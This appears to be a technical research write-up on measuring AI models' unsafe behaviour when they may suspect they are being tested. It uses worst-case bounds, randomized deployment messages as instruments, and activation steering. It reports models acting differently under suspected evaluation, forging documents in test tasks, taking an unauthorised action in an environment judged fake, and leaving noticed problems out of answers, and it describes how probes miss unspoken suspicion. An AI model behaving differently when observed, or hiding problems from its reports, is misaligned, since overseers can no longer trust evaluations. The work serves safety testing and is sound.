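The mark is a less reliable guide to what the model recognises without being told. The model marked 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 5% of its answers to HarmBench, fewer than the 15% it marked in real chats. The trained model marked 72% of its answers to prompts that the original Qwen had said looked like a test, against 17% for other prompts. But it marked only 11% of its answers where the original had suspected that the user was trying to test it, against 24% elsewhere. The mark seems to indicate that a question looks like an exam,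 but to miss suspicion about the user's motives, which matters more in safety tests. The training examples may have contributed, because the way they were selected favoured the kinds of benchmark the model was already marking.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the mark from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten probes, 22 readouts from a "Jacobian lens", which estimates what words an activation inclines the model to write, and activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation. They built all of these from the original Qwen, so none had any information about the mark's meaning. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each:

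| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chats | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Harmful requests with added test clues | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Harmful requests with placeholder names | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

No method reliably beat chance, and none beat it at all on the last set of harmful requests. Even these figures overstate performance, because they come from the best of many versions. When the researchers tried twelve directions unrelated to evaluation, the best of them had, by luck, a median of about 0.69, higher than the best probe's.

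A score of 0.72 is also not much use for sorting runs. If the scores of marked and unmarked runs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags half of the marked runs also flags about a fifth of the unmarked ones.

Montoya and colleagues are more optimistic about probes. Theirs scored 0.81 on one model and 0.71 on another, even in text from which they had removed every detectable mention of a test. But their task seems to have been easier. They distinguished test settings from deployment settings, whereas Donnelly and colleagues tried to identify which prompts the model had recognised. Some of the poor results in the marker study may also be due to the mark, since a probe that correctly detected suspicion about the user's motives would score badly against a mark that doesn't count it.

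### Correcting the range for missed suspicion

Testers can allow for runs in which the model suspected a test but they missed it. Let h be the largest share of all runs that the testers could have wrongly recorded as free of suspicion.

In the running example, 500 of the trained checkpoint's 1,000 runs are recorded as unsuspecting, and 50 of those are unsafe. The other 500 are recorded as suspecting. The worst-case range for the checkpoint's unsafe rate without suspicion is 5% to 55%. If h is 10 percentage points, up to 100 of the 500 runs recorded as unsuspecting belong in the suspecting group.

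If those 100 runs were all safe, the model may have behaved well in them only because it suspected a test. All 100 could have been unsafe without the suspicion, so the upper end rises from 55% to 65%. If the mislabelled runs instead include all 50 unsafe ones, suspicion may have caused those unsafe acts. Perhaps none would have happened without it, so the lower end falls from 5% to 0%. The range that covers both cases is 0% to 65%.

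To get the general formula, write B* for the recorded belief and B for the true one. The original range runs from Pr(Y = 1, B = 0) to 1 − Pr(Y = 0, B = 0). Mislabelling can make each of these two probabilities smaller than its recorded value by at most h, so

max(0, Pr(Y = 1, B* = 0) − h) ≤ E[Y(a,0)] ≤ min(1, Pr(Y = 1, B* = 0) + Pr(B* = 1) + h)

The range widens by h at each end unless it reaches 0% or 100% first.

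False alarms do less damage to the worst-case range. If testers wrongly record that the model suspected a test during a run, they discard an outcome they could have used, so the range is wider than necessary but not wrong. Testers with several imperfect measures of suspicion should therefore count the model as suspecting a test in any run that at least one measure flags.

In practice, the lower end of the range is more fragile. A developer with a limit of 1% could reject the trained model because at least 5% of its runs would be unsafe, but that argument fails once h reaches 4 points. A conclusion that training helped can be just as fragile. In the earlier variant where the trained checkpoint suspected a test in only 100 runs, its unsafe rate was at most 19%, compared with at least 24% before training. The conclusion holds only if the values of h for the two checkpoints add up to less than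 5 points.

Real values of h could easily be larger than that. In the marker study, a judge looking for remarks about test-like questions would have missed 621 marked responses out of 3,457 in total (18%), although that model had been trained to hide its belief. Opus 4.6 recognized tests when asked 43 percentage points more often than it mentioned them unprompted. h could exceed either figure, because the mark and the answers can both miss suspicion. Testers have to assume a value for h, and it is most useful to report how large h would have to be to overturn their conclusion.

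With the assumptions about direction, missed suspicion widens the range much less. The trained model's floor of 6% is its overall unsafe rate, which can be calculated without measuring belief, but its ceiling depends on that measurement. If 100 of the 500 runs recorded as unsuspecting were really suspecting and safe, the ceiling is 50/400, or 12.5%, instead of 10%. If h is the same for the earlier checkpoint, its ceiling rises from 30% to 34%, and the range for R(0) grows from 63–80% to about 54–83%.

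False alarms are no longer harmless under these assumptions, because they can push the recorded ceiling below the true rate. If a judge wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 unsafe runs as suspecting a test, the recorded ceiling would be 30/480, or about 6%.

### Partial belief

A model may consider a test possible without being convinced, but B has only two values, so testers must choose a cut-off, and their choice can greatly change the width of the range. Heidari and colleagues had a judge score mentions of a test from 0 (none) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour to the test). The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 scored above 0 in 6.1% of its responses, but nearly all of those mentions were weak or ambiguous and scored 1. Only 0.13% of responses scored 2 or more. The range would be about 6 points wide if any score above 0 counted as belief, but only about a tenth of a point wide if the cut-off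 were 2.

A run in which the model was mildly suspicious might have gone differently if a message had convinced it that the work was real, so the cautious choice is to count it as a suspecting run.

That choice widens the range less than setting h at 10 points does. Suppose that 100 of the trained checkpoint's 500 unsuspecting runs contain a vague hint of suspicion, and that 5 of those 100 are unsafe. Moving them to the suspecting group leaves 400 unsuspecting runs with 45 unsafe acts, and the range becomes 4.5% to 64.5%. The upper end is nearly the same as with h at 10 points, but the lower end stays above zero because the testers know which runs are doubtful.

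### Belief that changes during a long task

An agent may begin to suspect partway through a long task that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes did this during training when it got stuck and concluded that the problem was impossible or the environment was broken. In one case, the model had to use a database that nobody had set up, and it wondered whether this was a test scenario.

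If testers count a run as suspecting when the model suspects a test at any point, long tasks will produce very wide ranges. A model with a 2% chance of becoming suspicious at each step would do so at least once in 64% of 50-step runs.

The relevant belief is the one the model holds when it makes the decision. Donnelly and colleagues therefore define recognition step by step, with a first moment at which it becomes active. Suppose that the trained checkpoint has only one chance to falsify the log, midway through the task, and that in 300 of its 500 suspecting runs it became suspicious only after that chance had passed. Those 300 runs show how the model acts without suspicion. If 8 of them were unsafe, the range for the rate of falsification narrows from 5%–55% to 5.8%–25.8%.

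This works only if the testers can tell when the suspicion began, and the model may not write about it until later. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and found that it internally represented that language well before it wrote in it. If suspicion develops in the same way, then in some of the 300 runs the model already suspected a test when it made its decision, and the testers would have to include those runs in h.

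## Can telling or steering the model replace the bounds?

The ranges so far are wide because nobody assigned the model's belief. One remedy is the four-arm trial, which randomizes what each participant is told. This would be unethical with people, but with a model it only requires adding a sentence to the prompt. Testers could tell both checkpoints that they are in deployment, count the unsafe runs and calculate R(0) directly instead of bounding it. The six-arm trial, which is only a thought experiment for vaccines, would take just 6,000 runs at 1,000 per arm.

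Testers should run this experiment. But it gives R(0) directly only if the model believes every message and the messages change nothing except that belief, and there is evidence against both assumptions.

### Models need not believe the message

The model that Donnelly and colleagues trained adds a section sign to its answer when it recognises an evaluation. They measured how often it did so after three different statements about its situation:

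| Prompts | No statement | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 63.2% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 0.9% |
| Real chats | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

Testers need the "deployment" message for R(0), but it had little effect on most of the prompts. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that a model can be deployed and under evaluation at the same time, so it may judge by how the question looks instead of by the message.

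Telling the model "not an evaluation" almost eliminated the mark. The statement may have changed the model's belief, but the model had also learned a rule that only evaluations get the mark. It could therefore have left out the mark because of the statement while still recognising an exam question.

In scenarios where an agent can act against its operator, which are the closest to the log test, telling the model "evaluation" raised the share of marked answers only from 0.2% to 0.4%. The model may still have believed the statement, because the mark probably misses recognition in these scenarios. Donnelly and colleagues trained the mark on benchmark-style prompts and consider tasks with tools too different for it to carry over. The original Qwen, which had no mark, wrote that someone might be evaluating it in 13.5% of its answers to the same scenarios. Testers therefore still need another way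 to check whether the model believed them.

Telling the model that a run is real could strengthen its belief that it is being tested. Ordinary users don't say that they are ordinary users, so a prompt that does may look contrived.

### A message can act as an instruction

Telling a model that the work is real may also make it more careful without changing its belief about whether it is being tested. This is one possible explanation for the unexpected result Nayan and colleagues got with such a message.

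Suppose the trained checkpoint suspects a test in half of its runs, whatever the prompt says. Suppose also that the word "deployment" in the prompt makes it more careful, so its unsafe rate falls from 6% to 4%. The testers would report 4% as the rate in deployment, but real users don't tell the model it is in deployment, so it wouldn't take that extra care with them. The testers would also have learned nothing about how the model acts in the half of its runs when it doesn't suspect a test.

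One check is to try an equally serious sentence that doesn't mention tests or deployment, such as a reminder that the task matters. If it lowers the unsafe rate as much as the "deployment" message does, that message is probably acting as an instruction.

### Bounds from a message the model only sometimes believes

Drug trials have a similar problem when some patients don't take the drug they were assigned. The assignment is random, but patients choose whether to follow it. Statisticians can still use the assignment as an instrument, which is something random that changes who gets the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. The free samples of stomach medicine in Balke and Pearl's example were an instrument, and a randomised message to the model can be one for its belief that it is being tested.

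Let θ be the unsafe rate that the trained checkpoint would have if it took every run to be real. Earlier sections wrote this as E[Y(1,0)], on the assumption that the model believes what it is told. Here M is only what the prompt states, and the belief B may differ from it. Each message m then gives its own worst-case range:

Pr(Y = 1, B = 0 | M = m) ≤ θ ≤ Pr(Y = 1, B = 0 | M = m) + Pr(B = 1 | M = m)

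Messages are assigned to runs at random, so θ is the same for every message, as long as the messages affect behaviour only through belief. θ must therefore lie in all the ranges, between the highest lower end and the lowest upper end.

Suppose the testers give the trained checkpoint from the running example 1,000 runs with each message:

| Message | Runs without suspicion | Unsafe | Runs with suspicion | Unsafe | Range for θ |
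|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 50 | 500 | 10 | 5% to 55% |
| "Deployment" | 800 | 70 | 200 | 10 | 7% to 27% |
| "Test" | 50 | 5 | 950 | 15 | 0.5% to 95.5% |

The rate is between 7% and 27%. All of the improvement comes from the deployment message, because the model suspects a test in only 20% of the runs that include it. A tester who assumed the model always believed the message would count 80 unsafe runs in 1,000 and report 8%, but the rate could be as high as 27%.

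The same method works for the earlier checkpoint. Suppose that after the deployment message it suspects a test in 80 of 1,000 runs, 10 of them unsafe, and acts unsafely in 280 of the other 920. Its unsafe rate without suspicion is then between 28% and 36%, compared with 24% to 44% before. R(0) is at least 1 − 27/28, or 4%, and at most 1 − 7/36, or 81%, compared with −129% to 89% without messages. Without assuming anything about the direction of hidden causes, the testers can now conclude that training helped, but sampling error or a little missed suspicion could easily push the 4% below zero.

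The "test" message helps show what suspicion does, although it does not change the range for θ. If the checkpoint suspected a test in every run, its unsafe rate would be at least 1.5%, from the 15 unsafe runs in which it did suspect one, and at most 6.5%, if the 50 runs in which it did not were all unsafe too. Suspicion therefore lowers the unsafe rate by between 0.5 and 25.5 percentage points. With two messages that the model mostly believes, testers may be able to establish the direction of this effect instead of assuming it.

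### Checking the instrument

Different wordings of the same message should give ranges that overlap. Suppose a second deployment message adds that mistakes would harm a customer. The model suspects a test in 3% of these runs, and in another 2% it acts unsafely without suspecting one, so the range is 2% to 5%. No value of θ fits both this range and 7% to 27%. At least one of the wordings, presumably the one about harm, must have changed behaviour in some way other than by changing the model's suspicion.

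Overlapping ranges don't prove that the messages are valid. If the model had suspected a test in 15% of the runs with the second wording, the range would be 2% to 17%, and the testers would report 7% to 17%. That range is narrower, but its lower ceiling may only reflect the warning about customers. Taking the overlap of several ranges can favour the messages that break the rules.

Telling a model that it is in deployment also makes its belief harder to measure, because it may stop mentioning tests while still suspecting one. The share of missed suspicion, h, could therefore be largest in the runs that give the narrowest range. If h is 5 percentage points in those runs, the range of 7% to 27% widens to 2% to 32%.

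### What the linear program adds

Maringgele credits Balke and Pearl with sharp bounds for instruments. For a single rate such as θ, their linear program often gives the same bounds as intersecting the ranges. It can give narrower bounds if the message has the opposite of its intended effect in some runs.

Suppose instead that, with no message, the checkpoint suspects a test in half of its runs, and 3% of all runs are unsafe, all of them runs in which it doesn't suspect a test. After the deployment message, it is unsafe without suspecting a test in 5% of runs, suspects a test and is unsafe in 10%, and suspects a test and is safe in 10%. The range is 3% to 53% without the message and 5% to 25% with it, so the overlap is 5% to 25%.

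But consider the 10% of runs that were suspecting and unsafe. With no message, only 3% of runs were unsafe at all, so at least 7% must be runs that the message turned from safe to unsafe. Since these runs are unsafe when the model suspects a test, it can't have suspected one when there was no message. They are therefore safe without suspicion, and the ceiling falls by 7 points to 18%. In symbols, with M = 0 for "deployment" and M = −1 for no message, the extra limit is

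θ ≤ Pr(Y = 1 | M = −1) + Pr(Y = 0, B = 1 | M = 0) + Pr(Y = 1, B = 0 | M = 0)

which is 3% + 10% + 5%. In the main example, this limit is 6% + 19% + 7%, or 32%, so it doesn't improve on 27%.

Some runs do seem to be unsafe only when the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic examined the activations of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found cases where the model treated its environment as fake, recognised a chance to take an unauthorised action, and took it.

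The linear program needs a stronger assumption than the overlap does. The argument about the 7% compares the same runs under both messages, so it holds only if the message has no side effect on any kind of run. The overlap only requires the average rate without suspicion to be the same under every message. It is hard to believe that an added sentence meets the stronger assumption, so testers should be wary of the lower ceiling.

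### Steering the model's internal activity

Researchers can also try to change the belief without telling the model anything, by steering it. They look for a direction, a list of numbers that separates the model's activations on text about being tested from those on other text. They then add this direction to the activations to raise the model's awareness of tests, or subtract it to lower that awareness.

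Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) did this with three open models in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, an early version of *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, one version naming a plausible website and the other an obviously made-up one. A judge model marked the passages of reasoning that mentioned a test, and they trained a probe that recognised these passages with 93% to 95% accuracy. They then edited the models' weights instead of their activations, adding the probe's direction to the 800 rows of weights most closely aligned with it or subtracting it from them.

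The edits had a large effect on what the models wrote. On HarmBench, QwQ-32B mentioned a test in 22.9% of answers before editing, none after the edit against awareness, and 54.7% after the edit towards it. The researchers didn't see significant changes in whether the models carried out the harmful tasks, but thought that the judge might be missing partial compliance. They therefore wrote 150 simpler tasks in which a model could use a tool to forge documents, such as a student transcript from a real university, and counted how often it did:

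| Model | Unedited | Edited to be less aware | Edited to be more aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Only Qwen3-32B fits the idea that suspicion of being tested reduces unsafe acts. The other two models forged far more documents when the researchers made them more aware of tests. With 150 tasks, changes of two or three points could easily be due to chance, but the large changes go in different directions. If the edits changed only the belief, a tester who assumed that suspicion always lowers the unsafe rate would be wrong about at least one of these models.

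The edits probably changed more than the model's belief that it was being tested. The edit towards awareness raised the share of QwQ's answers that treated a task as hypothetical from 32.0% to 71.2% on the paired requests. A model that thinks nobody will use a forged transcript has a reason to produce one, whether or not it thinks it is being graded. Steering can also change which kind of test a model suspects. Zhuang and Aranguri's steering, for example, pushed Qwen3-32B towards suspecting capability tests.

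### Steering in system cards

Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. The test had 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in over 80% of them and never misbehaved, so the worst-case range for its unsafe rate without suspicion is 0% to more than 80%.

Anthropic then suppressed directions related to tests or fiction, one at a time, and each reduced mentions of tests. The most effective raised the rate of misbehaviour to 8% or 9%, while most of the others left it at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%. Suppressing ten random features reduced mentions by less and caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the network doesn't seem to cause misbehaviour by itself. If steering had removed the suspicion completely and changed nothing else, it would have replaced a range of more than 80 points with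 a figure of 9% or less.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on an earlier checkpoint, which comes close to measuring R(0). Mentions of tests fell to zero for almost every steering direction, and misbehaviour rose more than in the final model. Anthropic concluded that awareness of tests probably explained part of the improvement during training, but that the model had also genuinely improved. The comparison is imperfect because the same steering removed more of the suspicion from one checkpoint than from the other.

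The result also depended on the test. In a set of scenarios about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in only 10% of runs, and it never misbehaved, with or without steering.

A similar experiment on Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 makes the earlier one harder to interpret. Anthropic used 200 scenarios in which the model often mentioned tests, and suppressed three directions related to evaluation. It used five directions as controls, taken from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

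| Suppressed direction | Mentions of tests | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Behaving differently when observed | Fell significantly | Rose significantly |
| Being monitored | No significant change | Rose |
| Undergoing testing instead of having a conversation | Within the range of the controls | Within the range of the controls |
| Unrelated sentences | No consistent change | Comparable to the first row, or smaller |

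If removing a control concept, such as a departing train, can change behaviour about as much as removing the idea of being observed, the change in the first row isn't good evidence about belief. In the second row, misbehaviour rose even though mentions of tests didn't fall. Unless the model's unspoken suspicion fell, the direction for monitoring seems to affect behaviour in some way other than through belief.

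The steering direction that worked best is also the most likely to represent more than the belief that the model is being tested. Anthropic derived it from prompts about an agent that acts differently when someone is watching, so it may represent good conduct as well as observation. In the runs that changed most, Mythos 5 often noticed a problem while reasoning, then went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its answer. Anthropic suggests that awareness of a test may help the model act on its concerns, but steering could equally have weakened its caution directly.

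Anthropic thought such a mixture was less likely for Sonnet 4.5, because the prompts used to make its directions didn't mention good or bad behaviour. But even neutral prompts can produce a direction that changes something else. Anthropic's experiments support Aranguri and Bloom's finding that steering a model from "testing" towards "conversation" may just make it friendlier.

Donnelly and colleagues also found that steering only partly removes recognition. When they steered their model towards deployment, the share of marked answers fell from 5.0% to 0.2% on HarmBench, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on MMLU. A tester who wants to use steering as an instrument should therefore measure suspicion in the steered runs and calculate a range, as with a message. The range is valid only if steering has no other effect on behaviour, which is hard to believe given the controls for Mythos 5.

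Steering is more useful as a stress test. It can reveal misbehaviour that ordinary runs don't show, and testers can read the transcripts to see what went wrong. A low rate of misbehaviour under steering is weaker evidence, because steering may not have removed the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

### Rewriting the prompts

Making a test look more like real work is another way to reduce suspicion, and it can be simple. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing system prompt instructions to reflect on one's own thinking eliminated awareness of being tested, even in capable models.

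Anthropic has had some success building test scenarios from real coding sessions. Mythos 5 showed less awareness of being tested in these than in invented scenarios. Its probe scores were comparable to those from real sessions, but descriptions of its activations and its answers to follow-up questions still showed markedly more suspicion. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic again found that follow-up questions distinguished such scenarios from the real sessions, while probes did not. For invented scenarios in a real coding environment, the follow-up questions failed instead, which is another reason to use several measures.

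Rewriting a prompt to change whether the model believes it is being tested often changes other things too. The forgery tasks had a second version that named an invented "Test University", and the unedited QwQ-32B complied with 69.7% of those, compared with 36.2% of the tasks that named real universities. The whole gap shouldn't be attributed to the model suspecting a test, because a transcript from a university that doesn't exist is also unlikely to deceive anyone.

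Anthropic had the same difficulty when it rewrote some of Mythos 5's training prompts to resemble deployment. It made the user's request more realistic and added parts of the software that surrounds the model in real use. Some habits in how the model presented its work became less common, but the model's awareness of a grader fell only modestly. Anthropic concluded that other features of the prompts also influenced these habits.

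A rewritten prompt is therefore better seen as a new test than as a message. It has its own θ, so it would be a mistake to intersect its range with the range for the original prompts. Suppose that after rewriting, the trained checkpoint suspects a test in 15% of runs, and in another 8% it suspects nothing and acts unsafely. The range for the new prompts is then 8% to 23%. This range may be more useful than the old one of 5% to 55%, because the new prompts are closer to real work, but it doesn't correct the old one.

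Some scenarios will look suspicious however carefully testers write them. In one of Anthropic's, an earlier copy of the agent has left a note explaining how to undermine the security of its environment. Anthropic had another model rate scenarios for suspiciousness, and all of Anthropic's measures of awareness rose with the rating. If an event would also make a deployed model suspicious, removing the suspicion would make the test less realistic, and the ordinary unsafe rate would be a better guide than θ. Anthropic can't tell how often this applies, because it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparable stakes.

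### A suggested order of work

1. Save checkpoints from immediately before and after safety training. Make the prompts as realistic as possible before comparing the checkpoints, and give both the same prompts.

2. Try several deployment messages on a separate set of prompts. Keep the two or three that leave the least suspicion, and discard any that mention harm, care or consequences.

3. Run both checkpoints with randomly chosen messages: none, each deployment message, a test message, and a neutral sentence of similar length and tone. Use many prompts, and run each one several times with every message.

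4. For every run, record the prompt, the message, whether the model acted unsafely, and every available measure of suspicion. Note whether the suspicion came before the decision and which kind of test the model suspected. Count the run as suspecting if any measure flags it before the decision, or if the timing is unclear.

5. Calculate the range for each message and see whether the ranges overlap. If they don't, or if the neutral sentence changes behaviour as much as the deployment messages do, go back to the runs with no message.

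6. Work out how much missed suspicion would overturn the conclusion. Calculate margins of error by resampling whole prompts.

7. Steer the model last, with several unrelated directions as controls. Report the results separately and don't use them to narrow the range.

In the running example, the testers could then report any of four ranges:

| Evidence and assumptions | Trained checkpoint without suspicion | R(0) |
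|---|---|---|
| No messages, nothing assumed about direction | 5% to 55% | −129% to 89% |
| Random messages, nothing assumed about direction | 7% to 27% | 4% to 81% |
| No messages, both assumptions about direction | 6% to 10% | 63% to 80% |
| Random messages, both assumptions about direction | 8% to 8.8% | 70% to 73% |

The second row should be the main result if the messages pass the checks, and the first row if they don't. The last row applies the two assumptions from the vaccine method, with their directions reversed, to the runs with and without the deployment message. That row's range is so narrow that sampling error would matter more than its width, and a single tempting scenario that looks contrived could make it wrong. Testers can still report it beside the main result, as long as they name the assumptions and explain why they expect them to hold for these prompts.
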